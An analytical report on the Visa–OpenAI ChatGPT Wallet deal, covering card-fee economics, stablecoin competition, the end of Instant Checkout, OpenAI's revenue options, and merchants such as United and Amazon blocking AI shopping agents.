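Much of this spending is already on cards, though. Developers usually leave a card with their cloud provider and pay monthly. If Codex buys $100 of computing from the same provider on the same card, Visa gains nothing. Visa might gain if the agent split that spending into 20 purchases of $5 each, because it also charges a fee per transaction. Its processing revenue would rise from about 8 cents to around $1.70. But the sellers' fixed processing fees would also rise, from 30 cents to $6 at the list price used above, so they might ask for prepayment instead.

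Invoices involve much larger sums. Suppose a furniture maker owes a supplier $20,000 for timber. If it paid by Visa card, Visa would earn perhaps $60 at its average yield, as much as on 240 pairs of headphones. But the supplier would pay about $500 in card fees at 2.5%, while a bank transfer might cost it a few dollars or nothing. This is why many suppliers refuse cards for large bills. An AI agent that reads the invoice, matches it to the order and schedules the payment would save the furniture maker some clerical work, but it would save the same amount if the furniture maker paid by bank transfer.

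Visa has ways to narrow the gap. Some buyers value the few weeks of credit that a card gives them, or the controls it puts on staff spending. Visa also offers flexible interchange on some business products, including one for travel companies, so the fee can be lower where the standard rate would drive the supplier away. These features have helped its commercial business grow without agents. The OpenAI deal might help it grow faster by putting a Visa payment inside the software that handles the invoice, though neither company has yet explained how.

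### The threat from stablecoins and bank payments

The deal may matter to Visa as much for protecting its card fees as for bringing in new business. AI agents might learn to avoid those fees, which would give Visa a reason to secure a place in the most popular chatbot even if it earned little there at first.

Investors took this possibility seriously in late February 2026, when Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published a post called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", which it described as "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, agents look for savings for their users around the clock and soon find the card fee, which Citrini put at 2–3%, according to Webull's *Mastercard In Crosshairs*. The agents switch to stablecoins, which settle payments almost instantly and for "fractions of a penny", as DL News (2026) quoted Citrini. According to Stocktwits, the turning point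 in the scenario comes when Mastercard reports its results for the first quarter of 2027.

The post appeared on a Sunday, and by Monday's close Visa's shares had fallen 4.5% to $306.52, Mastercard's 5.7% and American Express's 7.2%, according to Circlo. Bloomberg's *Stablecoin Firms Bet Big on AI Agent Payments That Barely Exist* (2026) gave a smaller figure of up to 5%.

These falls don't show exactly how much investors feared stablecoins, because Citrini's scenario was about a wider economic crisis in which AI also destroyed many of the white-collar jobs held by American Express customers. That may be why American Express fell furthest, but it also had more to lose from stablecoins because it keeps the part of the fee that usually goes to a bank.

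According to Yahoo Finance's *Visa, Mastercard Aren't The Real Casualties In Citrini's AI-Stablecoin Scenario*, the head of a company that builds payment systems for AI agents replied that Citrini had the direction right but had misidentified the main losers. The headphone example gives some support to the second point. If the shopper paid in stablecoins, her bank would lose about $3.00 and Visa about 25 cents. But Visa depends more on card payments than a bank does, and it has no deposits or mortgages to fall back on.

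Bloomberg replied in its headline that there were hardly any agent payments to divert. It also reported that the sell-off had faded while the idea behind it had spread to earnings calls and product launches. Visa's shares reached a record $414.60 in late October, according to trend.at's *Visa erzielt Rekordumsatz von 46 Milliarden Dollar* (2026). That was 35% above their close on the day of the sell-off, and three weeks before ChatGPT Wallet launched. Investors had evidently stopped treating the threat as urgent, though the share price doesn't show whether they were right.

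Visa says it will profit from stablecoins too. McInerney said in July that the company was investing in every layer of the technology, and Visa has launched a platform for partners to issue and move stablecoins. It also supports cards that let people spend a stablecoin balance at ordinary shops. These cards protect Visa's income because the payment still runs over its network and the shop still pays a card fee. They handled $3.7 billion in payments in the year covered by the 2025 annual report.

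Banks can also settle what they owe through Visa in stablecoins. By March 2026, they were doing so at a rate of about $7 billion a year, less than one two-thousandth of Visa's payments volume. These programmes show that Visa is preparing for stablecoins, but they are too small to show that Visa could replace its card revenue. In its annual report, Visa also names cross-border payments, on which it charges its highest fees, as one of the two best uses for stablecoins.

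### Whether a place in ChatGPT removes the threat

The weak point in Citrini's scenario is that the shopper doesn't see the card fee. The shop pays it, and she gets part of it back as rewards. Suppose her card pays 1.5% back, or $2.25 on the headphones. It also lets her pay weeks later and dispute the charge if the headphones never arrive. If the price were the same either way, an agent that served her interests would choose the card over a stablecoin.

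The shop could change that with a discount. It pays $4.65 to accept the card. If a stablecoin payment cost it 15 cents in all, it could take $3 off the price and still be $1.50 better off. The shopper would gain 75 cents compared with using her card. Few people would change how they pay to gain 75 cents, but an agent could compare the two offers for her every time. Many merchants would like to make such offers. They have fought Visa over interchange for years, and Visa set aside about $469 million for that litigation in the last quarter of its 2026 financial year.

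In ChatGPT Wallet as OpenAI launched it, the user picks the card, so for now agents don't have the control over payment that Citrini assumed they would. Visa also benefits from habit, because someone who has saved a card and finds that it works may not look for another way to pay.

But these protections depend on how OpenAI designs its product. OpenAI already expects users to eventually delegate purchases fully, and no published term stops it from adding bank accounts or stablecoins to the wallet. Stripe, one of its partners in the wallet, is also behind the Machine Payments Protocol, so OpenAI already works with a possible supplier. It might also have a financial reason to add these options. It takes no commission today, but it could later ask for part of the $1.50 that the shop saves when the shopper doesn't use a card. Bank payments could also become a more serious rival once the wallet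 opens in countries such as Brazil and India, where people already use their phones to pay shops directly from their bank accounts.

So the deal delays the threat but doesn't remove it, and is only partly responsible for the delay. OpenAI could hardly have launched a shopping service for Americans without accepting cards, because nearly all of its likely customers have one and few hold stablecoins. Visa does gain time to improve its own stablecoin products and to get banks and merchants used to its agent tokens. Visa earns $46 billion a year, so a few more years of card payments would be worth a great deal to it, if it was really at risk of losing them.

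Rewards and dispute rights protect Visa least in payments between businesses. A coding agent that buys computing power has no use for airline miles and may never need to dispute a charge. A supplier owed $20,000 also cares a lot about a $500 fee. Cheaper payment methods therefore have their clearest advantage in the part of the deal that could bring Visa the most new revenue.

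## The case that OpenAI gains most

The argument that OpenAI gains most from the Visa deal is that card networks give it the reach it failed to build alone, and that it can start charging merchants again once people are used to buying through ChatGPT. OpenAI's Instant Checkout attracted few merchants and few buyers. It charged merchants a 4% commission on purchases in ChatGPT, which would have been $6 on $150 headphones. Visa would earn about 25 cents on the same sale.

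### How Instant Checkout worked

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in the United States in September 2025. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026) describes how a user asked ChatGPT for a product and got recommendations from across the web. If the seller had joined the programme, the user could confirm the delivery details and pay without leaving the chat. The seller shipped the order and handled returns and customer support. Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, was one of the first to join, with millions of items. Walmart followed in November with about 200,000 products, according to Search Engine Land.

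Ortutay and Sweet reported that merchants thought the 4% commission was too expensive. Spree Commerce, which sells software for online shops, says the commission came on top of the usual payment and platform fees. A small shop that pays $4.65 to accept a card for the headphones would have paid $10.65 in total, about 7% of the price.

The commission can be a fair price for a customer the shop wouldn't have found otherwise. But ChatGPT also sent shoppers to merchants' own websites, where the commission didn't apply. Etsy told Modern Retail that it valued this traffic. So a merchant could stay out of Instant Checkout and still get some of the same customers.

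### Few merchants and few buyers

Shopify, whose software runs millions of online shops, was also a launch partner. Its president, Harley Finkelstein, told investors on 3 March 2026 that only around a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. A month earlier, Shopify had put the number closer to 30, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*.

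But the low number doesn't prove that merchants rejected the offer. TechRound quoted Finkelstein as saying that Shopify was waiting for the AI companies "to continue to open the doors". He expected thousands more merchants to go live within weeks. OpenAI removed the feature on 4 March, the day after his investor conference, according to the timeline in Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*.

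OpenAI also had practical reasons to let merchants in slowly. Spree Commerce says that by February OpenAI still had no system for collecting US state sales taxes. Ortutay and Sweet called the process prone to errors, and Forrester gave examples, such as ChatGPT showing out-of-stock items and products that sellers had never meant to offer there. The feature never got the coupons, loyalty programmes and store pick-up that one retail executive told Modern Retail it would also need before it was ready.

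The best sales evidence comes from Walmart. Daniel Danker, who leads its AI work, told Wired that shoppers were three times less likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT than when they clicked through to Walmart's website. Customers often already had other things in their Walmart basket, and he said they feared getting five boxes when they wanted one, because Instant Checkout bought each item separately.

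Suppose 1,000 people look at the $150 headphones. If they all click through to the retailer's website and 3% buy, the retailer makes 30 sales, worth $4,500. If they use Instant Checkout instead and buy at a third of that rate, the retailer makes 10 sales, worth $1,500, and pays OpenAI a $60 commission. The retailer would lose far more from the missing sales than from the commission, so a lower fee alone would probably not have saved the feature.

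Walmart's comparison isn't a clean experiment, because the products on sale inside ChatGPT may have differed from those that required a click, and people who click through may be more serious about buying. Walmart also prefers to have customers on its own site. But Etsy reported low sales too, and Forrester's March survey of regular users of AI search tools found that they used the tools least for completing purchases. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) reported that under 1% of people bought, against an industry average of 3–4%. That figure fits Walmart's, although its origin is unclear.

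### Whether OpenAI retired the feature or scaled it back

News reports describe the end of Instant Checkout in different ways:

- **Retired or shut down:** Ortutay and Sweet wrote that OpenAI "retired" it in March, and Shopifreaks wrote that OpenAI had confirmed it was "shutting down" the feature.
- **Paused:** Retail Systems called it a "pause" and said that an OpenAI spokesperson had confirmed the news.
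- **Scaled back:** OpenAI's statement to The Information, which broke the story, included the words "temporary" and "scale back", according to Forrester. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) wrote that OpenAI had "pulled back".

These accounts mostly agree on what changed for shoppers, who could no longer buy directly from a product listing in ChatGPT. "Retired" is accurate for that original feature, while "scaled back" describes the wider shopping effort, which OpenAI kept. In a blog post on 24 March, OpenAI said that the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide". ChatGPT would focus on helping people find products, and merchants would use their own checkouts.

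Some retailers then built apps that run inside ChatGPT. Walmart's app lets customers link their accounts, use the loyalty programme and pay Walmart directly. These apps gave retailers the features they had missed, but OpenAI still depended on each retailer to build one. Shopify said it wouldn't build an app, according to Shopifreaks.

### What OpenAI gains from ordinary card numbers

The wallet's tokens work in ordinary checkouts, so OpenAI no longer needs a contract with each merchant, though some merchants still block agents. Ortutay and Sweet wrote in June that the deal would let agents buy from "potentially any merchant that accepts Visa", while Visa's earlier attempts had covered one retailer or a small group.

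This also solves several problems that hurt Instant Checkout. The shop's own website calculates the sales tax, checks the stock and applies any coupons. An agent can put five items in one basket, which should then ship in fewer boxes. OpenAI no longer has to rebuild these functions for every kind of merchant.

Whether more people will want to buy is less clear. Someone reading about headphones in ChatGPT can click through to the shop in seconds, so Instant Checkout saved them little effort. A dot that compares shops, fills the basket and completes the form saves more, even though the user still has to approve the order. The weak demand for Instant Checkout is a reason to doubt that a large audience for product advice will automatically produce many buyers, but it doesn't show that the wallet will fail.

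Only part of the extra reach is due to Visa. OpenAI already worked with Stripe and could presumably have used Stripe's virtual cards, as Meta does for Muse, without signing its own agreement with Visa. Visa's agent tokens should lead to fewer refused payments, but Mastercard and American Express supply tokens too.

The new route gives OpenAI access to many more merchants, but OpenAI has given up, at least for now, its direct means of charging them. Under Instant Checkout, it could charge 4% because merchants had joined a programme with that fee. A shop that never signed a contract hasn't agreed to pay a commission. When a dot makes a $150 purchase through an ordinary checkout, the shop receives the full amount minus its usual card fees, and OpenAI has no automatic way to take $6 of it.

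### How OpenAI could earn from purchases

According to the CNBC report that Constantin cited, OpenAI takes no commission "for now". It could charge one later, but it has announced neither a rate nor a date. On 31 August, almost three months after the Visa deal, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) did not include commission on purchases among the parts of the company's business, which it listed as advertising, consumer subscriptions, enterprise products and usage-based access for developers.

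#### Commission

Commission could still become a meaningful business for OpenAI with much less spending by users than Visa would need. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of September (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*), so an extra 1% would be $500 million. The table estimates how much ChatGPT's users would have to spend each year to produce that amount. The 1% commission and the share of interchange are hypothetical, and the last column divides the required spending by 1.2 billion weekly users.

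| Charge | OpenAI's income on $150 | Spending needed for $500 million | Spending per weekly user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% commission | $6.00 | $12.5 billion | $10 |
| 1% commission | $1.50 | $50 billion | $42 |
| A tenth of the bank's interchange | $0.30 | $250 billion | $208 |

The comparable figure for Visa was $130 per weekly user, all of it new card spending. OpenAI could also charge for purchases that people would have made anyway, which bring Visa nothing new. This is the best numerical argument that OpenAI has more to gain.

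The case that OpenAI gains most depends on it finding someone to pay the commission. OpenAI could offer merchants extra services, such as better product listings, and charge them for sales through those listings. It already encourages businesses to upload product data and set up profiles in ChatGPT, so it could offer the services to businesses that have done so. But merchants rejected a 4% commission when they could get visitors without paying it, and they can now get completed sales without paying it too. A lower rate seems more likely, at least for merchants that ChatGPT's users would find anyway.

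#### Advertising

OpenAI already earns substantial revenue from ads in ChatGPT. It reported on 31 August that they had reached an annualised $1 billion in less than 200 days, with tens of thousands of advertisers. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, said in early December that the rate had risen to $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Annualised figures assume that the recent pace continues for a year, and Cyber Monday is one of the busiest days for advertising, so the $2 billion rate is probably a better guide to an ordinary month. To earn $2 billion a year from a 4% commission, OpenAI would need $50 billion of annual purchases.

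The wallet could make these ads more valuable. A headphone maker that advertises in ChatGPT wants to know whether people who saw the ad bought the headphones. If they pay with the wallet, OpenAI has a record of the purchase and might be able to show that the ad worked. That evidence would help, because MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) noted that advertising agencies had said they weren't seeing results from ChatGPT's ads. A 10% increase in a $2 billion ad business would be worth $200 million, the same as a 4% commission on $5 billion of purchases.

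This link between ads and the wallet is an inference. Nayak is responsible for both monetisation and payments, which suggests OpenAI is at least thinking about the two together. But the wallet started with paying subscribers, while OpenAI describes advertising as a way to support its free service, so the two may share few users so far. Ads also lose some of their value if an agent chooses the product and the user only approves the total. OpenAI could charge for influencing the agent's choice, but that would conflict with the impartial product rankings it emphasised when it launched Instant Checkout.

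#### Subscriptions and usage

The wallet may already be bringing in some subscription money, because only paying users can have it. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, and consumers provide about half of its revenue, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). That is roughly $5 billion a quarter, or up to about $200 a year per paying user. The actual average depends on how many of those users are on business plans and how much of the consumer revenue comes from ads. At $200, keeping one subscriber for another year would bring in as much as the old commission on 33 pairs of headphones.

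OpenAI hasn't said that it expects the wallet to sell subscriptions. If it opens the wallet to everyone, people will no longer need to subscribe to get it. But OpenAI would have to make the wallet widely available to earn much from commission or advertising, so it can't get the full benefit of subscriptions, commission and advertising at once.

Business customers might be worth more. If Codex could buy a $20 hosting account itself, it could keep working instead of waiting for a person, and OpenAI would earn more from customers who pay by usage. This effect on usage is an inference.

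#### Fees from banks or networks

OpenAI might also collect money from card networks and banks. Apple charges banks a small fee when their customers use Apple Pay, and Visa pays incentives to win card business. A network or bank could pay OpenAI to suggest its card first, though users currently choose the card themselves.

Neither OpenAI nor Visa has disclosed any such payment. The amounts would probably be modest, because the bank earns about $3 on the headphones and has to pay for the cardholder's rewards from that. Visa earns only 25 cents, so it has even less to share. A tenth of the bank's interchange would bring OpenAI 30 cents, one-twentieth of the old commission, but OpenAI could collect it without charging any merchant.

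### Why OpenAI wants another source of income

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second. Its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Dina. So it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned, down from $2.50 in the previous quarter.

Commissions on purchases can't cover OpenAI's losses soon. A loss of $10.9 billion a quarter is nearly $44 billion a year. For a 4% commission to cover that, ChatGPT users would have to spend about $1.1 trillion a year through the wallet, equal to 7% of all payments on Visa cards.

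A purchase business matters more as a way to earn from people who don't subscribe. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, but only a little over 100 million, perhaps one in twelve, pay for a subscription. The others cost money to serve, and many will never pay for a plan. But they do buy things like shoes and train tickets, so OpenAI could earn from them through merchants or advertisers.

The latest growth also came mainly from businesses. Enterprise revenue doubled in the third quarter and now makes up about half of the total, 凤凰网 reported. That implies revenue grew by about $2.5 billion from businesses and only $0.8 billion from consumers. OpenAI has also been cutting prices aggressively, so it has good reason to look for consumer income that doesn't depend on charging more for ChatGPT.

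OpenAI's plan to list on the stock market adds to the pressure. The company announced on 8 June that it had confidentially submitted its registration papers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). The Visa deal followed two days later, though there is no evidence that OpenAI timed the announcement for investors. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put the company's value at $852 billion. At that price, investors need reasons to expect much higher earnings, and a role in everyday shopping is a plausible one.

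OpenAI has since postponed the listing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). It now expects to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). In the meantime it is raising private money, but it cut its target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped. It also lowered the valuation it wanted from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. By November it had completed $11 billion of the round (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026).

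The delay gives OpenAI a few more months to show that people use the wallet, but probably too little time to build a large commission business. MediaPost's *OpenAI Files IPO, Eyes Ad Tools Powered By General Intelligence* (2026) predicted that the listing would increase pressure to earn more from advertising, which can grow without new agreements about checkout fees. An AI company can also grow quickly without a purchase business. Anthropic, which leaves payment to the retailers that use its models, reported almost $17 billion of revenue in the same quarter, though it counts sales through cloud partners more fully than OpenAI does.

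### The cost of a free wallet

The wallet currently costs OpenAI money and brings in no direct income. Each purchase uses computing power because an agent has to search shops, read pages and fill in forms. OpenAI also has to run the approval system and help customers when something goes wrong, and it may have to pay the networks for tokens. Visa earns its usual fee whenever someone pays with a Visa card, whether or not the wallet is profitable. On the terms known in early December, Visa therefore earns more from a wallet purchase than OpenAI does.

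Nayak told CNBC that OpenAI wanted to put relationships first, focusing on merchants and its network partners and "start building out a really great foundation". Building relationships before charging a commission is sensible after Instant Checkout. OpenAI asked for 4% before it could show merchants that the feature would increase their sales, and few took part. Without a commission, merchants have one less reason to turn the agents away. OpenAI can also use the free period to learn which purchases fail and whether people buy again.

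OpenAI could more easily charge shops later if the wallet brought them customers they couldn't get elsewhere. A shop might accept a $1.50 fee on the $150 headphones if the buyer was new and came through ChatGPT. It would have little reason to accept one when a regular customer asked a dot to reorder from its website. OpenAI would have to tell these sales apart, or set a fee low enough that shops would pay it on both.

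## Whether agents can buy wherever Visa is accepted

More than 175 million merchant locations take Visa. The Next Web reported in June that OpenAI's agents would, in principle, be able to pay at any of them, but in practice they can use far fewer. Visa's network guarantees only that the merchant takes Visa. For a purchase to go through, the merchant also has to allow the agent on its website and accept the order after its fraud checks.

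### What the 175 million figure counts

An agent can buy only from businesses that take orders online, but many of the 175 million locations are physical shops. A coffee chain with 10,000 cafés would presumably add 10,000 to Visa's total, although it has only one website. A market stall with a card reader adds one and may have no website. Some businesses that do sell online deliver only locally, so an American with ChatGPT Wallet has little use for a French supermarket that delivers around Lyon. Visa doesn't appear to publish how many of its locations sell online, so outsiders can't work out how many web shops the 175 million includes.

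A count of merchants also doesn't show how much people spend at each one. Suppose 100 shops sell online and the largest takes $40 of every $100 that people spend. If only that shop turns agents away, agents can still use the other 99, but those shops account for just 60% of the spending. Amazon and United Airlines, which are among the largest sellers in their markets, both refuse outside agents.

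### United's ban

On 11 November 2026, two days before OpenAI launched the wallet, United banned AI agents in its contract of carriage, the terms passengers accept when they buy a ticket. The contract now prohibits the "use of AI Agents to make, modify or service a Ticket" or to buy any other product or service (Schlappig, 2026, *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*).

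United defines an agent very broadly, to include AI-enabled browsers and any other software that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" to search for, book or manage what United sells. The definition applies "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions", so ChatGPT Wallet's main safeguard, the user's approval of every purchase, makes no difference under United's terms. Schlappig thought the wording could also cover the tools travellers use to find flights they can book with miles.

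United's ban exempts agents that have the airline's written permission, and search engines may still index its public pages, according to *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* (Southern, 2026). The terms also prohibit AI companies from using United's data to support their models' answers. Steele reports that the policy covers access through travel agencies and aggregators too, so an agent can't get around the ban by booking through another site. OpenAI could ask for permission, but neither it nor United appears to have announced any.

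Cross (2026) reported in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines* that United can cancel a reservation that an agent makes in breach of the terms. So a dot might get past United's technical defences, pay for a seat and still leave its user without a flight.

*United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers* (Vasile, 2026) gives the airline's official reasons as data privacy and regulatory compliance. According to Cross, Federal Aviation Administration rules require passengers to make certain affirmations at check-in, and United says passengers can't legally delegate these to an automated system. That is a good reason to keep agents out of check-in, which the ban also covers, but it doesn't explain why an agent can't book a seat. Cross also reports that Scott Kirby, United's chief executive, has said the airline wants to avoid a new intermediary between itself and its customers.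 This commercial reason explains the ban on booking much better.

### How Amazon blocks outside agents

Amazon started earlier, in November 2025, when it changed its robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a site automated visitors may read. The new rules barred ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches live pages for ChatGPT (Modern Retail, 2025), and OpenAI's search crawler. But a robots.txt file is only a request, and EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that bots can ignore it.

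Amazon went further with Muse, Meta's personal agent, and began blocking it less than two weeks after Meta launched it in September 2026. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon did this because Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Users who sent Muse to the store saw a popup that read "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, appears to store customers' login details, and collects data from their accounts. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, because it uses them from secure storage.

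Muse could already pay with Stripe's virtual cards, and Amazon takes cards. Muse's users still lost access because Amazon objected to the agent, not the payment. A Visa token in ChatGPT Wallet would run into the same problem. CNBC reported when the wallet launched that Amazon stops agents from buying on its site, as Constantin noted.

Amazon isn't opposed to shopping agents in general. Its experimental "Buy for Me" agent buys from other retailers inside Amazon's app, and the company has signalled that it may work with outside agents in future, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*. Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which she said should operate openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. On that view, OpenAI would have to negotiate with Amazon, much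 as it did with merchants for Instant Checkout.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The main US court case on shopping agents is between Amazon and the AI search company Perplexity. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Amazon had asked Perplexity about a year earlier to stop using agents on its site. Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant that can shop. Amazon sued, and on 9 March 2026 a federal district court in California ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued.

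The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled that order on 4 August. Amazon had relied on a federal anti-hacking law and a similar Californian one, which apply to people who access a computer without authorisation, so the judges had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the site. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant as a tool.

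The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and its cybersecurity concerns unconvincing, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court said the order against Perplexity would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

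Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If that statement was about how the assistant reaches Amazon's site, it would affect the central fact in the ruling. There seems to have been no further decision by early December, so Perplexity is under no order to stay off Amazon's site, and the courts have yet to decide whether it broke Amazon's terms.

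*Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) called the August decision "an early and influential guidepost" for retailers. But the decision gives agents no right to use a retailer's site. Amazon can still block them technically and sue for breach of its terms of service. OpenAI may also have less protection than Perplexity. Cooley warns that an agent faces more legal risk if it doesn't connect through the user's own computer, and OpenAI's dots are always on, so they presumably run on its servers and contact shops from there.

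### The merchants' case for refusing agents

Security is the reason merchants most readily give for keeping agents out. A shop that lets an agent into a customer's account is letting in software that it didn't choose and can't inspect. ChatGPT Wallet hides the card number, but an agent that books a flight still needs the passenger's name and date of birth, and perhaps the password to a frequent-flyer account. If a malicious website tricks the agent, or a thief steals the stored passwords, the airline has to deal with the angry customer. The airline also can't easily check how well the AI company protects those passwords.

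Merchants also stand to lose contact with their customers. Someone who visits a shop's website sees its other products, may join its loyalty programme and may come back unprompted. When an agent visits, the shop may get little more than an order and a delivery address. Aviation Week reported a warning that airlines could lose influence over prices, extras and loyalty this way, much as many hotels gave online travel agencies too much power decades ago because they wanted bookings quickly.

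Merchants make a lot of money from add-on sales and advertising, which both depend on people looking at the page. If an airline's customers spend an average of $30 per booking on bags and seat choices, the airline loses $30,000 in revenue on every 1,000 bookings made by agents that decline these extras to get the cheapest fare. SiliconANGLE suggested that the real reason for Amazon's action against Perplexity could be to protect the tens of billions of dollars it makes from advertising beside its products, because targeted advertising doesn't work unless people look at the products. Amazon hasn't confirmed that motive, but it has complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages.

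Merchants also have reason to be wary of OpenAI as a new middleman, because it hasn't promised to keep the wallet free of commission. If a merchant's customers get used to ordering through ChatGPT, the merchant will have little leverage when OpenAI asks for a fee. A merchant also loses the least by refusing at the beginning. On the day of its ban, United gave up hardly any bookings from ChatGPT Wallet, which hadn't yet launched and would start with a small group of users. United can still grant permission later, on negotiated terms. A merchant that admitted every agent from the start would find it much harder to shut them out once many of its customers relied on them.

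### The merchants' case for letting agents in

The main risk for a shop that refuses agents is that they may buy from someone else. If an agent is comparing three shops that sell the same headphones and one of them blocks it, that shop probably loses the order. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Puts Etsy and Shopify Inside ChatGPT’s Shopping Cart*, Karen Webster said that for consumers, a product missing from an agent's results "effectively does not exist". She made that prediction when Instant Checkout launched, but the service then attracted few buyers. As long as so few people buy through agents, a shop that blocks them loses few sales.

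Merchants also get better terms than they did under Instant Checkout, since they pay no commission and still control prices, delivery and returns. Perplexity makes a more principled argument, summarised in Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, that an agent inherits its user's permissions. On this view, a customer who may shop on a website may also send an assistant to shop there for her.

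Whether a merchant gains from letting agents buy depends largely on what its customers would do if it refused. Suppose a shop makes a $45 profit when someone buys headphones on its website, including $10 from add-ons that an agent would skip. Ten customers want to use an agent.

| The shop's decision | Orders | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the agent | 10 | $350 |
| Blocks it, and five customers come to the website anyway | 5 | $225 |
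| Blocks it, and nine come anyway | 9 | $405 |

With these figures, blocking agents is profitable if at least eight of the ten would come to the website themselves. A little-known headphone shop can't count on that, but Amazon might, since so many people start their shopping there. United might too, on routes where it has few competitors or with passengers who collect its miles. The merchants with the best reasons to refuse agents therefore tend to be large, so an agent could have access to most web shops but still miss a good part of online spending.

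### Why shops reject genuine agent orders

When OpenAI launched the wallet, it warned that merchants' websites may turn agents away by accident and that fraud systems may flag genuine purchases, according to Constantin. The payment may then be declined, or the shop may cancel the order later.

These mistakes are understandable, because an agent can look a lot like a thief testing stolen cards. It may connect from a data centre instead of a home, fill in the whole form within seconds, and pay with a token, which gives the shop a card number it may never have seen. A human customer would rarely do all three at once.

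Tokens help an agent more with the issuing bank than with the shop. Visa sends the bank signals about the agent, but the shop's filter may receive only an unfamiliar card number entered in an ordinary payment form. Websites that haven't prepared for agents can accept a token because it looks like an ordinary card number, but that resemblance can also keep them from recognising the order as a trusted one.

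Shops could accept a lot of risk before such orders became unprofitable. Suppose the $150 headphones cost the shop $105, so it makes $45 on a genuine sale and loses $105 on a fraudulent one. Ignoring card fees, it breaks even if 30% of the orders are fraudulent. In practice shops are much stricter, partly because card networks can penalize them for too many chargebacks. But a filter trained on human shoppers' orders may greatly overestimate the risk of an agent's order, and the shop misses out on $45 each time it rejects a genuine one.

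### What OpenAI and Visa are doing about it

OpenAI published a playbook for merchants alongside the wallet. It explains, among other things, how to let ChatGPT's agents through a firewall. Merchants probably do this mostly by telling their security software which visitors to admit. *Agentic commerce in production*, OpenAI's technical guide for the earlier checkout, asked merchants to approve a published list of internet addresses that OpenAI's systems use. This is simple, but an address shows only that a request came from OpenAI, not who the customer is or whether she approved the purchase.

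OpenAI's work with fraud-screening firms could have a faster effect. Each firm checks orders for many merchants, so one change to its system could stop it from rejecting genuine ChatGPT orders at all of them. OpenAI's payment-processing partners could make similar changes for their own merchants. OpenAI hasn't explained what data it gives these companies, and none seems to have published before-and-after approval rates for agent orders.

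Visa's main answer is the Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets a shop check an agent's identity. The agent digitally signs its requests with a secret key that only its operator holds, and the shop or its security provider checks the signature against a matching public key. A fraudster can write "ChatGPT" in the label a program sends to a website, but can't produce the signature without the secret key. Signatures also expire quickly, so a copied one soon stops working.

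Another Visa programme, Agentic Ready, lets issuing banks test payments by agents and find out whether their systems would refuse genuine ones before many customers depend on these payments. A successful test doesn't affect a shop's website or its own fraud filter.

No figures are available for how widely merchants use any of this. The Next Web listed Microsoft, Stripe, Shopify and Worldpay as partners in the Trusted Agent Protocol, but a partnership doesn't show how many shops check the signatures. Shopify could matter most, because it could in theory switch on the checks for millions of small shops at once. In June, Visa's product page still described the wider system as "currently in the process of deployment". Visa's count of its AI partners doesn't measure merchant use either, because it covers companies that build or run agents, not shops that allow them.

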